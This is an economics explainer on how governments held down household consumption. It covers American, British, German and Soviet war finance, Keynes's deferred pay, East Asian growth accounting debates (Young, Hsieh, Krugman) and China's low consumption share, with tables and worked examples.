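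In Siberian towns, thousands of kilometres from the front, 29 people in every thousand died in 1942. The rate in the Siberian countryside was 21, even though more very young and old people lived there. Harrison attributes the fall in death rates after 1942 to the most vulnerable people having already died, not to better conditions.

### Did Americans consume more during the war?

According to official figures, American households consumed slightly more during the war than before it, but the economic historian Robert Higgs argues that they consumed less. The table compares real household consumption per head, with 1939 set to 100. The figures in the official column are total real consumption divided by the population.

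| Year | Official figures | Higgs |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 100 | 100 |
| 1940 | 104 | 104 |
| 1941 | 108 | 109 |
| 1942 | 107 | 104 |
| 1943 | 108 | 102 |
| 1944 | 110 | 102 |
| 1945 | 115 | 107 |
| 1946 | 126 | 126 |

The two columns differ mainly because Higgs uses Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz's price index instead of the official one. If the law fixes the price of a steak, a butcher can sell a fattier cut at that price or secretly charge more. Official statisticians then record no inflation, so they overstate how much meat people get for their money. Friedman and Schwartz estimated that official figures understated the price level by 3.7% in 1943 and 7.7% in 1944.

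Geofrey Mills and Hugh Rockoff made a smaller correction, putting the error at 4.9% in 1944, while Kuznets made a larger one, putting it at 13.4%. Consumption per head in 1943 and 1944 was 3–4% below its 1941 level even with the smallest correction, and below its 1939 level with Kuznets's. All three corrections are for the prices of total national output, so they are only approximate for consumer goods. Higgs thinks his own correction is too small, because weapons prices rose less than civilian prices.

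No price index can properly account for goods that disappeared. The government stopped companies from making cars for civilians and limited purchases of petrol, tyres, shoes, meat and coffee. Landlords who could not raise rents neglected repairs. People also worked more. The average week in manufacturing rose from 38 hours in 1940 to 45 in 1944, and the injury rate rose too. Price Fishback, in a chapter of Broadberry and Harrison's book, agrees with Higgs that adjusted consumption was lower throughout the war than in 1940, but Higgs's own figures show the same level in 1942 as in 1940 and a higher one in 1945.

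The historian Harold Vatter objected that Higgs divides by the wrong population. More than 11 million Americans were in the armed forces by 1944, and the military budget paid for their food and clothes. At Higgs's prices, household consumption per civilian was about 1% higher in 1944 than in 1941. This overstates civilian consumption because it assumes that soldiers bought nothing themselves. Higgs found the objection unsettling because it means that conscripting millions of men makes civilians look better off, simply by removing those men from the average. Harrison makes a similar point about Germany, where some of the apparent loss in household consumption was food that men were now eating in the army.

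Most Americans remembered the war as prosperous, and Higgs thinks they had some reason to. After a decade of unemployment, almost everyone who wanted a job had one, and he accepts that civilians probably lived better than in the 1930s. Black workers who moved from the rural South to northern and western factories often gained a great deal. Incomes also became more equal, so poorer households could consume more even if average consumption fell.

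Fishback's review of research on military spending helps explain why the early and late war years differed. Robert Gordon and Robert Krenn estimated that each extra dollar of military spending raised total output by $1.80 while many workers and factories were idle, but by only $0.88 once manufacturing reached capacity in the second half of 1941. Robert Barro's estimate for the war was about $0.60. At $1.80, each dollar of military spending raises output in the rest of the economy by 80 cents, whereas at $0.60 it reduces it by 40 cents. Much of that loss was in private investment, which fell by 64% in real terms between 1941 and 1943.

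The evidence is consistent with a modest fall in consumption per head after 1941, from a level well above that of the Depression, while people worked much more. Even if Higgs is right, households sacrificed far less than those in any of the other four countries.

### Keynes's problem

Wartime governments had to stop people from spending money they had earned. John Maynard Keynes explained why in his 1940 pamphlet *How to Pay for the War*. War work raises the total wage bill because more people have jobs and many work overtime. But the extra output is military goods such as shells and uniforms, so the shops have no more to sell than before, and probably less.

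Suppose workers take home 130 a week between them, up from 100 before the war. They want to save 10 and spend 120, but at current prices the shops have only 80 worth of goods.

inflationary gap = what households want to spend − goods available at current prices = 120 − 80 = 40

If the government does nothing, workers bid prices up by half and pay 120 for goods that used to cost 80. The extra 40 goes to shopkeepers and manufacturers as profit, which the government can then tax or borrow. Governments can therefore finance wars through inflation, as they did in the First World War. But workers give up goods and get nothing for them afterwards, while business owners hold the government's bonds.

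Keynes proposed deferred pay. The government would withhold part of each worker's wages, credit it to a blocked savings account and release it after the war, ideally during a slump, when factories were short of customers. Workers would consume no less than they would under inflation, because the supply of goods would be the same either way, and they would also own a claim on future goods. Keynes also wanted family allowances and low-priced basic supplies to protect the poor.

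Britain adopted a modest version in 1941, when it raised income tax and promised to repay part of the increase as "post-war credits". It relied mainly on ordinary taxes, voluntary savings, price controls and rationing. Suppose that, in the example, higher taxes reduce spending by 15, deferred pay by 5 and war bonds by 8. Households still want to spend 92, but only 80 worth of goods is available. The government can let prices rise by 15%, or it can hold prices down and find another way to divide up the goods.

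### Taxes, bonds and ration points

The United States used almost all of these methods except deferred pay. Taxes supplied about 44% of the $397 billion the federal government raised between mid-1940 and mid-1946, according to Losman, Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt in *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*. Fishback reports that the number of households paying income tax rose sixfold. In 1943 the government began withholding tax from wages, so workers never had that money to spend.

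Keynes advised the Americans to raise taxes sooner. Many of his American followers disagreed, because they worried more about a return of the Depression than about inflation and believed price controls could handle the excess demand. The government therefore had to borrow heavily. About 85 million people bought war savings bonds, often with a tenth of their weekly pay. Bonds restrained spending less than deferred pay would have, since buyers could cash them in after sixty days. They worked partly because there was so little to buy.

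Losman and colleagues estimate that between 1941 and 1945, personal taxes absorbed 23% of the inflationary gap, individuals' holdings of government securities 17%, growth in bank deposits 24% and higher prices 29%. These figures can't separate patriotic saving from saving forced by shortages.

Price ceilings were hard to enforce. In April 1942 the government ordered shops and manufacturers not to charge more than their highest March price. At first the order left out 40% of the food sold in shops, and food prices kept rising, which gave unions a reason to demand higher wages. Congress extended the controls in October, and in 1943 local volunteers began checking prices in neighbourhood shops. Wholesale prices rose only 7% between 1942 and 1945. But with price ceilings alone, scarce food would have gone to whoever queued first.

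Sugar was simple to ration because one bag is much like another, so everyone could have half a pound a week. Tinned food was harder, because a fixed allowance of peas is useless to someone who wants peaches. Britain and Germany had already dealt with this problem for clothing by giving people points. From March 1943, every American, including babies, received 48 points a month for tinned and processed food. Buying a tin took both money and points, and officials required more points for scarcer foods.

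Suppose a tin of peaches requires 16 points and a tin of peas 8. A family with 48 points can buy three tins of peaches, six of peas or a mixture. If peaches run out while peas pile up, officials can raise the number of points needed for peaches. Points then balance supply and demand as money prices normally do, but everyone starts with the same number. Shoppers could choose which tins to buy, but only from what the government left for civilians after setting aside the army's share.

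Governments also cut spending by banning the production of some consumer goods, such as cars. A family that couldn't buy a new car had no reason to take out a loan for one. American instalment credit fell from $6.4 billion in August 1941 to less than $2 billion by the end of the war, although credit rules also contributed.

Germans received wages and ration cards, found little to spend the rest of their pay on, and put it in the bank. The banks lent it to the government. Officials called this "noiseless" war finance because savers financed the war without having to choose to. Germany avoided American-style bond drives, which might have failed publicly and reminded people of the war loans that had become worthless after 1918. From late 1941, workers could also put part of their wages into frozen accounts in return for tax relief, a voluntary scheme similar to Keynes's deferred pay.

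As Soviet shops emptied, receipts from turnover tax, the government's most convenient tax, fell from 106 billion roubles in 1940 to 66 billion in 1942. The government replaced some of the money by raising personal taxes fourfold and selling bonds that people could not easily refuse, but cash in circulation still almost tripled by 1945. Price controls held in state shops, except on alcohol and tobacco, so the excess money went to peasant markets, where townspeople spent their savings on food. Farming households, who had little to buy with their earnings, saved nearly two-fifths of their cash income in 1942.

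### What became of the savings

When the war ended, households in all these countries had large savings and few goods to buy. Whether these forced savings kept their value depended on what their governments did next.

American households recovered most of what they had given up during the war. In early 1946 the country held about $226 billion in cash, deposits and other assets easily turned into cash, roughly a year's output. When military orders stopped, factories returned to making cars and refrigerators, and people had the money to buy them. The mass unemployment that several of Keynes's American followers had expected did not occur. By Higgs's figures, consumption per head rose by 18% in a single year. Official figures show about half that rise because they show a smaller fall during the war.

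Fishback thinks wartime savings drove the postwar boom. Higgs replies that savings alone cannot create prosperity; otherwise governments could produce it by printing money. Factories also had to be free to make civilian goods, and firms had to expect customers. Both could be right if savings provided the demand and the end of military production freed factories to meet it.

Inflation reduced what the savings could buy. The official consumer price index rose by about a third between 1945 and 1948, but the Friedman–Schwartz index, which covers all output, rose by only 16%. Some of the price increase recorded after the war had probably happened during it, when price controls hid it.

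British savers had to wait much longer. The government needed exports to pay for imports and foreign debts, so it kept many goods off the home market. It rationed bread from 1946 to 1948, which it had never done during the war, and meat until 1954. It gradually repaid the post-war credits that Keynes had promised workers, the last of them in the 1970s, by which time inflation had destroyed much of their value.

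German savers lost nearly all their wartime savings. After the defeat, the country had plenty of Reichsmarks but little to buy at legal prices, and people often traded with cigarettes instead. In June 1948 the western occupation authorities introduced the Deutschmark. Savers eventually received 6.5 new marks for every 100 old ones, so their wartime saving had in effect been taxed at more than 90%. Goods appeared in shop windows almost at once, partly because traders had been holding them back until they could sell them for money that would keep its value.

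In December 1947 the Soviet government ended rationing and replaced the currency, giving one new rouble for ten old ones in cash. Savings accounts of up to 3,000 roubles kept their full value, and larger ones lost part of it. During the war the state had let peasants sell their surplus food at whatever price they could get, and prices were high. Peasants who had kept the notes at home were hit hardest, losing most of what they had earned.

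### Russia since 2022

Russia has fought its war in Ukraine without imposing anything like these controls. Its 2026 budget originally allotted about 13 trillion roubles to national defence, or 5% to 6% of GDP. Some war costs fall under other headings, but even a total several percentage points higher would be a small fraction of the Soviet share in 1942.

Russian household consumption dipped in 2022, then grew quickly in 2023 and 2024. Households had more to spend because the government paid soldiers large signing bonuses and arms factories raised wages to compete for scarce workers. Output also grew fast enough to supply both the military and households. Military spending rose from roughly 4% to 7% of GDP while output grew by roughly 8% over two years, which left almost 5% more output for other uses. The United States had also increased military and civilian output together, on a much larger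 scale, before its factories reached capacity in 1941.

Russia now has less room to do this. GDP was only 1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and Vedomosti's *Росстат оценил рост ВВП в III квартале в 1%* (2026) attributes the growth to consumer demand. *More Rubles, Less Buying Power* (Trickett, 2026) reports that real disposable incomes rose by 3.4% over the same period, while fixed investment in the first nine months of 2026 was 8.5% lower than a year earlier. On these figures, the cuts have so far fallen on investment, as they did in the United States after 1941. Much of Russia's earlier investment boom was in arms and related industries, and Trickett says that infrastructure and most other sectors suffered.

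As with Higgs's figures, the real change in income depends on which measure of inflation is used. Average pay in August was 10.7% higher than a year earlier. That is a real gain of about 4% with official inflation of 6–7%, but a loss of about 4% with the rate of nearly 15% that Russians estimated in surveys. People in many countries overestimate inflation, so the survey figure is probably too high. Trickett still suspects that price pressures are stronger than the official rate suggests, and doubts that households feel confident, because demand for New Year holidays was down by 13%. However, purchases of electronics, children's goods and clothing in November were 1–4% higher than a year before, according to Kommersant's *Ноябрьские акции увеличили продажи непродовольственных товаров на 1–4% за год* (2026).

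Russia has relied on high interest rates to restrain spending. These reward people for saving rather than preventing them from spending. The government has also been raising taxes, and Trickett expects budget cuts to affect households in 2027. The labour shortage makes such measures harder to avoid. Russia's working-age population has been shrinking by about 0.8% a year since 2010, and the war is killing and injuring men who could otherwise work.

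## Did East Asia's fast growers hold consumption back, and did it pay?

Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore raised investment to Soviet levels in peacetime, and their households became rich. In all four, household consumption fell as a share of GDP during the decades of fastest growth. The table's investment figures for South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore come from *The Tyranny of Numbers* (Young 1994). Singapore's consumption figures come from CEIC's *Singapore Private Consumption* for 1961 and *Drivers of Private Consumption in Singapore* (Hlatshwayo 2026) for 1990. The table's other figures are rounded from national accounts.

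| | Household consumption, % of GDP | Investment, % of GDP | Growth in consumption per head, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 65 (1955) → 52 (1970) | 20 (1955) → 36 (1970) | 5% a year |
| South Korea | 85 (1960) → 50 (1988) | 5 (early 1950s) → almost 40 (1991) | 4.5% a year |
| Taiwan | 73 (early 1950s) → 48 (mid-1980s) | 10 (early 1950s) → 27 (1975) | 5% a year |
| Singapore | 90 (1961) → 46 (1990, % of national disposable income) | 11 (1960) → 47 (1984) | 3.5% a year |

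The last column is a rough minimum. It takes growth in output per head and assumes that the whole fall in consumption's share happened in the same years. *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (Krugman 1994) puts that growth at 7.7% a year for Japan in 1963–73, and Young puts it at 6.6–6.9% for the other three in 1966–90. Singapore's output per head rose almost fivefold between 1966 and 1990, so even if consumption's share halved, the average person consumed about two and a half times as much at the end.

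Part of that gain came from a larger share of people working. The employed share of Singapore's population rose from 27% to 51%, mainly because families had fewer children and more women took jobs. Output per worker grew by only 4.0% a year.

### Compulsory saving and cheap credit

Singapore's main tool was the Central Provident Fund, a compulsory savings scheme begun in 1955 under British rule. Koh (2014), in *Singapore’s Social Security Savings System*, reports that contributions rose from 10% of wages at the start to 50% in 1984–85. Employers and workers each paid half of this 50%, according to National Library Board (2005). A worker with a wage of 100 therefore took home 75 while her employer paid 125, and the 50 that went into her account was 40% of the cost of employing her. The government cut the rate to 35% in 1986.

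Workers still owned the money. The fund paid 6.5% interest from 1974 to 1986, and from 1968 members could use their savings to buy government-built flats. Koh finds that 44% of all contributions have gone into housing. New housing counts as investment in GDP, so the scheme held down consumption partly by steering families towards buying homes.

Singapore's government also earned large profits. Fernald and Neiman (2011) report that state boards running businesses such as utilities and telecommunications had surpluses averaging 13% of GDP in 1975–84, and take this as a sign of monopoly pricing. Such pricing takes money from households much as the Soviet turnover tax did. Hopf (2004), in *Saving and Investment*, estimates that the government controlled at least 80% of national saving between 1965 and 1999 and decided where to invest two-thirds of what it controlled.

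South Korea relied more on directed credit. After a coup in 1961, Park Chung-hee's government took control of the main banks and steered their loans to exporters and, in the 1970s, to industries such as steel and shipbuilding. Favoured firms could often borrow at interest rates below inflation, so depositors were subsidising them. Families and small firms had to borrow from informal lenders, who charged much more. The government also restricted unions and strikes, and used tariffs and bans to keep out foreign consumer goods. South Korean factories were exporting colour televisions in the late 1970s, but the government did not let them sell the sets at home until 1980.

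In Japan, many families kept their savings at the post office. The finance ministry lent this money to public bodies that built roads and housing or financed industry. Regulations also capped the interest banks could pay. If a family had 1 million yen in the bank at 5% when a free market would have paid 7%, it lost 20,000 yen a year to whoever borrowed the money.

Low interest rates may not have made Japanese families save more. They leave savers with less income to spend, but also make saving less rewarding. The shortage of consumer loans probably mattered more, because a family that couldn't borrow had to save up for a house or a car.

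### Saving that people chose

Fast growth can raise a country's saving rate even if nobody becomes thriftier. Suppose every worker saves 20% of her pay and spends those savings in retirement. Suppose also that there are as many retired people as workers. If pay never changes, workers save 20 out of 100 while retired people spend 20, so the country saves nothing. If pay quadruples in a generation, workers save 80 out of 400 while retired people still spend 20, so the country saves 60 out of 400, or 15%. The rate rises further if there are more workers than retired people, as there were throughout the region.

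In Singapore, national saving rose from −2.4% of national income in 1961 to 11.2% in 1965 and 45.6% in 1984. Hopf finds that voluntary saving drove the early part of this rise, helped by a growing share of the population in work. Over the whole period to 1999, rising income had the largest effect and the compulsory Provident Fund the second largest. People and the government partly offset this compulsory saving by saving less in other ways.

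Hopf also compared Singapore with other countries. Singapore's population structure and other conditions outside the government's control predict a saving rate around the world average. Accounting for its success in trade raises the prediction somewhat, but it comes close to the actual rate only after a further adjustment for belonging to a group of successful Asian economies. That adjustment can't show that Singaporeans saved by choice, because some other governments in the group were also holding down consumption.

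### Young's growth accounting

Young wanted to know how much of the region's growth came from using more labour and capital. Growth accounting answers this by subtracting the contribution of each from the growth of output:

productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

The shares are the percentages of income that go to owners of capital and to workers. For Singapore in 1966–90, Young's figures give:

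8.5 − (0.53 × 11.5) − (0.47 × 5.7) = −0.3% a year

Singapore's economy grew by 8.5% a year for 24 years with no growth in total factor productivity. Young's measure of labour gives more weight to educated workers, so better schooling counts as extra labour rather than higher productivity. The table gives average annual growth in per cent, excluding farming in South Korea and Taiwan. Hong Kong's figures run to 1991.

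| | Output | Capital | Labour | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 7.3 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Singapore | 8.5 | 11.5 | 5.7 | −0.3 |
| South Korea | 10.4 | 13.7 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Taiwan | 9.6 | 12.3 | 5.1 | 2.4 |

Taiwan's estimated productivity growth falls to 1.9% if its government's output is measured the way most countries measure it. Young concluded that productivity in these economies had grown at respectable rates, but no faster than in many rich or Latin American countries.

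Krugman used these results to compare the region with the Soviet Union. He wrote that Singapore had grown through "a mobilization of resources that would have done Stalin proud". Many of the changes could happen only once. Singapore had raised the employed share of its population from 27% to 51% and could not nearly double it again, and it could hardly raise investment from 40% of output to 70%. Krugman therefore expected growth to slow as returns to capital diminished, though he thought the region would still grow faster than the West for at least a decade. He excluded Japan from the comparison because its productivity had grown quickly in the 1950s and 1960s.

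The productivity figures partly support the comparison. Ofer estimates that Soviet productivity grew 1.6% a year in the 1950s, the same rate Young found for South Korea. But productivity figures don't measure what households got from either economy.

### Hsieh's challenge

If Young was right about Singapore, the return on capital should have fallen by more than half over the period. Capital grew 3.0% a year faster than output while its share of income stayed about the same, so each unit of capital must have earned 3.0% less every year. *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?* (Hsieh 2002) found instead that the return stayed roughly constant.

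Hsieh's method measures productivity from what workers and owners of capital earn. If the same labour and capital produce more, somebody's income must rise:

productivity growth = (labour's share × wage growth) + (capital's share × growth in the return to capital)

Output per unit of labour grew by 2.8% a year in Young's data. With stable shares, this implies that wages grew at the same rate. If the return to capital fell by 3.0% a year, the formula gives (0.47 × 2.8) − (0.53 × 3.0), or −0.3%, as before. If the return stayed constant, the result is 1.3%. Hsieh's own estimates for Singapore average 1.8% a year for roughly 1970–90, against −0.5% by Young's method. The two methods give almost the same results for South Korea and Hong Kong.

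Hsieh suspected that Singapore's national accounts overstated investment. Young had replied to an earlier version of the argument in *Alternative Estimates of Productivity Growth in the NICs* (1998), which defends the investment figures and reports that correcting errors in Hsieh's calculations removes most of the gap.

Fernald and Neiman offer an explanation for the rest. Hsieh estimated the cost of capital from ordinary bank lending rates, but in the 1970s the government lent to foreign investors and state-linked firms at about 3 percentage points less. It also gave them tax breaks, and the tax rate foreign manufacturers actually paid fell from about 40% to less than 10% by 1990. Hsieh's figures therefore describe the firms without this help. Fernald and Neiman estimate that these firms' output grew by about 6% a year with rising productivity, while that of favoured firms grew by almost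 10% a year with falling productivity. For the whole economy, they estimate slightly negative productivity growth, close to Young's figure. The subsidies seem to have attracted a great deal of capital without making the economy more productive.

### Why households gained more than in the Soviet Union

Exports gave East Asian firms customers before their own households could afford much. But foreign demand filled only part of the gap left by low household consumption. South Korea imported more than it exported in most years until the mid-1980s, so investment filled the gap there. Foreign demand filled more of the gap in Taiwan, whose external surplus was around a fifth of GDP by 1986.

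Exporting also forced firms to make things that people wanted. A South Korean company whose televisions kept breaking down would lose its American customers, while a Soviet factory with a guaranteed buyer could keep making faulty ones. Factories that already made televisions for Americans could also start selling them in Seoul as soon as the government allowed it. In Feldman's model, planners who want to raise consumption must first build the textile mills, but East Asian countries already had them.

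Workers also became harder to find. According to Young's figures, labour's share of South Korea's non-farm income rose from 64% in the early 1970s to 71% in the late 1980s. Most of the rise came before mass protests forced the government to accept free elections in 1987, so democracy can't have caused it. Because consumption's share of GDP kept falling until 1988, households were probably saving more of what they earned.

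Democracy probably did help afterwards. Thousands of strikes followed the 1987 protests, and South Korean wages rose quickly. South Korea extended health insurance to everyone in 1989 and Taiwan did so in 1995, which gave families less reason to save for medical bills. Consumption's share of GDP recovered to well over half in both countries but has since fallen back below half.

In Singapore, where the same party has governed since 1959, labour's share stayed near 47% from the late 1960s to 1990. The government let employers bring in foreign workers, which made local labour less scarce. Consumption's share has not recovered either. In 2024 it was 38% of national disposable income, the lowest of the 31 advanced economies in Hlatshwayo's study. Its share of GDP was lower still, at 31% in 2025, partly because foreign companies own much of the profit in Singapore's GDP.

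Hlatshwayo attributes Singapore's low consumption mainly to a smaller share of old people than in other rich countries and to labour's low share of income, which is 10 percentage points below the average. Each extra percentage point of labour share is associated with 0.44 points more consumption, so the low labour share would account for about 4 points of the consumption gap. These are correlations, and the study's main model does not capture the effect of compulsory saving schemes like the Provident Fund. According to a separate IMF calculation, Singapore's pension system contributes at most 1.6% of GDP to the country's external surplus.

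### The Soviet comparison since 1994

Krugman was right that growth would slow. Park and Lau (2015) found that it had slowed in all four economies Young studied. But they slowed after becoming rich. By 1999 Singapore ranked seventh in the world for price-adjusted income per head, according to Hopf. The Soviet economy stalled at a much lower income. Krugman had himself noted that Singapore, unlike the Soviet Union, had always used its resources fairly efficiently and had simply been short of capital and educated workers. Japan, which he had set apart for its productivity growth, has grown slowly since the early 1990s, and Singapore has overtaken it.

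Singapore may still have saved too much. Its saving rate of about 45% in the mid-1980s was near the golden-rule rate if capital's true share of income is about a half, but well above it if the share is closer to a third, as Fernald and Neiman estimate. Hopf calculates that Singapore could have cut its saving between 1965 and 1999 by at least 3% of its total income over that period without using its capital any less efficiently.

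Hong Kong, another small trading city, offers a rough test of whether Singapore's extra investment was worthwhile, because Hong Kong's investment share stayed about the same. Over 24 years, output per head grew by 5.7% a year in Hong Kong, or 3.9-fold in total, and by 6.6% a year in Singapore, or 4.9-fold. If Singapore's investment rose from about 20% to 40% of output over that time, the output per head left for everything else rose only about 3.7-fold, slightly less than in Hong Kong. Singapore's output per head has since moved well ahead of Hong Kong's, which may be the delayed gain predicted by Feldman's model. But household consumption is less than a third of Singapore's GDP, compared with about two-thirds of Hong Kong's.

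## How does China keep household consumption low without rationing?

China has full shops and no rationing, but household consumption was only 39% of GDP in 2023, compared with an average of 59% in OECD countries, according to the think tank CSIS (2025). The share was just over half of GDP in the early 1980s and about 47% in 2000, according to national accounts. It had fallen to 36.6% by 2007, according to the economist Roach in *China's Last Structural Paradox*. It reached a low of roughly 35% around 2010 and has since recovered only to about 40%.

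Household consumption's share of output fell mostly while output was growing by about 10% a year, so households could still buy more each year. According to official figures, real output per head is now more than twenty times higher than in 1980. Even with consumption's share falling from 51% to 40%, that means consumption per person rose at least fifteenfold. These figures may overstate growth, but no plausible correction would show that consumption per person fell.

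### Low income or high saving?

Households can consume a small share of GDP because they receive little of it or because they save much of what they receive. Chinese households saved 31.3% of their disposable income in 2023, against an OECD average of 5.4%, according to the World Bank (2025). If their consumption was 39% of GDP, their disposable income must have been about 57% of GDP. The same calculation gives about 62% for the OECD. The two middle rows of the table show what China's consumption share would be if it matched the OECD only in household income share or only in saving rate.

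| | Household income, % of GDP | Saving rate | Household consumption, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57 | 31.3% | 39 |
| China with the OECD saving rate | 57 | 5.4% | 54 |
| China with the OECD income share | 62 | 31.3% | 43 |
| OECD average | 62 | 5.4% | 59 |

On these figures, saving explains about three-quarters of the gap. This is probably an overestimate, because the OECD's usual saving rate deducts wear and tear on homes and the Chinese rate does not. If OECD households save 12% before that deduction, saving explains a little over half.

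*No Quick Fixes* (2024), by the research firm Rhodium Group, puts more weight on income. It argues that lowering the saving rate alone would not raise spending much, because poorer households have little saving to cut. Richer households, which account for much of the high average saving rate, would spend only part of any extra money, while poorer households would spend most of it if they had it.

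### How a capped deposit rate works

Until 2015 the Chinese government capped the interest that banks could pay on deposits, as the Japanese government had done during Japan's years of fast growth. Suppose a bank needs a gap of 3 percentage points between its deposit and lending rates to cover its costs. In a free market it pays savers 5% and charges borrowers 8%. If the government caps deposit rates at 2%, the bank lends to industry at 5%.

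A family with 100,000 yuan in the bank now earns 2,000 yuan a year in interest instead of 5,000. A steelmaker that borrows the same amount pays 5,000 yuan in interest instead of 8,000. The family has in effect given the steelmaker 3,000 yuan a year, and this transfer never appears in the government's budget. If prices rise by 3% a year, the family's savings also lose about 1% of their purchasing power.

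Cheap credit also changes what firms build. A steelworks that earns 6% on its cost loses money if it is financed with a loan at 8%, but makes a profit if the rate is 5%.

The family might save less because the return is poor, but if it has a fixed savings goal, it has to save more. To have 500,000 yuan in twenty years, it must put aside about 15,100 yuan a year at 5% interest and 20,600 at 2%. The World Bank cites studies of Chinese provinces in which households saved more when real interest rates fell. An interest-rate cap lowers such families' consumption both by reducing their income and by making them save more of it.

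Banks have had more freedom to set interest rates since 2015, but officials still guide them. Household deposits were 165 trillion yuan in September 2025, or 122% of GDP, about twice household loans. If official guidance lowers all interest rates by one percentage point, households lose 1.65 trillion yuan a year on their deposits but save about 0.8 trillion on their mortgages and other loans. The net loss is about 0.6% of GDP. Financial repression on this scale can explain only a small part of today's low consumption share. It probably mattered more in the 2000s, when households had much less debt and so gained little from cheap loans.

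### Profits, taxes and local officials

Households do about half of China's domestic saving, which was 43% of GDP in 2023. Companies and the government do the rest with income that households never receive. State firms contribute by keeping profits. If a state telecoms company spends 100 million yuan of profit on another office tower, the money counts as corporate saving and investment, whereas pensioners could have spent it if the company had paid it into a pension fund. The World Bank recommends that state firms pay regular dividends.

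The government also gives firms grants, tax breaks, and cheap credit and land. The IMF estimates that this support cost about 4% of GDP in 2023, while state aid in the European Union was about 1.5% of GDP in 2022. Chinese officials think the estimate is too high because it relies on firms listed on the stock market, which receive more help than other firms.

China raises far more from taxes on sales than from personal income tax, so taxes fall heavily on people who spend most of their income. A family that spends everything it earns pays twice as large a share of its income in sales tax as one that saves half. The IMF recommends taxing high earners and capital more, which would leave more money with people likely to spend it.

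Local governments in China have financial and political reasons to favor investment over consumption. They pay for more than 90% of social spending, according to Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reforms to Reduce China's High Household Savings*. A new factory brings jobs, tax revenue and higher growth figures, which have long helped officials win promotion, while a better clinic mostly adds to spending. China also collects some sales taxes where goods are made, so a city can gain more from a car plant than from residents who buy cars. The government plans to move collection closer to the buyer. Xinhua's *China elevates consumption to strategic priority with first dedicated five-year plan* (2026) cites the economist Huang Yiping, who lists local governments' preference for investment among the main obstacles to higher consumption.

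### Saving for illness and old age

The Chinese government spends about 3.5% of GDP on health care, compared with 7.2% in the OECD, and 3.1% on social security, compared with 8.2%. Xu and colleagues note that a broader definition raises the social security figure to 5.6%, which is still low. Rural migrants and informal workers receive an average pension of 223 yuan a month, or 12% of rural income per head. Pensions for urban employees with formal jobs replace 41% of their earnings. Unemployment insurance covers 47% of urban employees.

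Xu and colleagues compared about 240 Chinese cities and their surrounding areas between 2012 and 2022. Where local governments spent 10% more on health care, rural households' saving rate later fell by about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points for the same increase in social security spending. Urban households hardly changed their saving, perhaps because they already had better protection.

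Under the *hukou* system, migrants who keep a rural registration can't use all of a city's public services. In 2023 they made up 27% of the urban population. Urban households without an urban registration save 6.8 percentage points more of their income than otherwise similar households with one.

The extra saving is large for migrant families but has little effect on national consumption. If these families make up 27% of urban households and save 6.8 percentage points more of their income than they otherwise would, the average urban saving rate rises by 1.8 points. That lowers national consumption by less than 1% of GDP, and the effect is smaller still because migrants earn less than average.

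In 2014 the government set out to settle 100 million migrants in cities by 2020, mostly in smaller ones, but it fell short. Rhodium Group's *How Can China Boost Consumption?* tracked ten areas of economic reform and found that, by 2021, labour policy had gone backwards more than any other.

### Do the official figures miss consumption?

Economists in China argued publicly in 2025 over how weak consumer spending was, as Caixin Global's *The Consumption Conundrum Dividing China's Economists* (2025) describes. Caixin Global's *How to Boost Consumption in China?* (2025) reports that official figures understate consumption because of statistical methods and price differences, but that most studies still find consumption's share of GDP low for structural reasons.

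Housing is one likely source of error. National accounts treat homeowners as tenants who pay rent to themselves, and count that imaginary rent as consumption. Most Chinese families own their homes, so if statisticians set the rent too low, they miss a lot of consumption. They also miss the same amount of GDP, which limits how far a correction can raise the share:

corrected share = (39.9 + missing consumption) ÷ (100 + missing consumption)

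Household consumption was officially 39.9% of China's GDP in 2024. Correcting for missing consumption would raise the share to about 43% if the missing amount is worth 5% of GDP, and to about 45% if it is worth 10%. China would reach the OECD average only if statisticians were missing consumption worth 47% of GDP, which is more than all the household consumption they now record.

Adding government health spending to household consumption widens the gap between China and the OECD, because richer countries provide more free health care. China's share of GDP rises from about 40% to 43%, while the OECD's rises from 59% to 66%. The official comparison therefore understates the difference between what people in China and the OECD receive.

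Official figures can also overstate consumption growth. Rhodium Group thinks they did in the early 2020s, because other data show household spending falling in 2022 and recovering only modestly afterwards.

### Suppression or thrift?

Roach proposed in *How Should Chinese Consumers Rebalance?* that China aim for a consumption share of 50% by 2035. Many readers replied that the Chinese are thrifty by nature. Chinese officials made a more careful version of this argument to the IMF, saying that culture, an ageing population and the country's stage of development drive much of the saving, so policy can reduce it only slowly.

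Culture can't easily explain why migrants save so much more than their registered neighbours. It also doesn't explain the recent rise in saving, from 29.6% of household income before the pandemic to 32.4% in early 2026, according to the World Bank's *China Economic Update* (2026). Real house prices had fallen by 23% since mid-2021, which made families feel poorer, and jobs had become less secure.

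But known policies don't explain all the saving either. *How China's Economy Can Pivot to Consumption-led Growth* (Garcia-Macia, 2026) estimates that the IMF's full set of proposed reforms could raise the consumption share by about 4 percentage points in five years. Doubling rural social spending would contribute 2.4 points, and giving urban registration to 200 million migrants another 0.6. The IMF's longer report estimates 1.8 points for social spending and 1.0 for registering only 100 million migrants, so the total is more reliable than the estimates for individual reforms.

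A four-point increase would close about a fifth of the gap between China and the OECD. The rest reflects low household income and perhaps a good deal of saving that people would choose under almost any government, since fast growth also raised saving elsewhere in East Asia.

Low deposit rates, subsidies to firms and undistributed state profits are clearer cases of suppression, because they take income from households without their consent. Meeting Roach's target would require household consumption to grow by 7% a year for a decade while the rest of the economy grew by 3.3%.

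### Has China wasted its investment?

In 2007 China invested about 41% of GDP and grew by 14%, so each extra yuan of output took about 3 yuan of investment. In 2025 it invested 38.8% of GDP and grew by 5%, so each extra yuan took almost 8. Some of this fall in efficiency is unavoidable because capital has diminishing returns and the workforce is shrinking. The World Bank also blames investment in the wrong places, and the IMF estimates that industrial subsidies lower GDP by about 2% by steering resources to less productive uses.

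Investing too much may do less harm than investing badly. In the Solow model with a capital share of one third, a country that invests 38.8% of its output forever eventually consumes only about 1% less than the maximum. But the model assumes that everything the country builds is useful.

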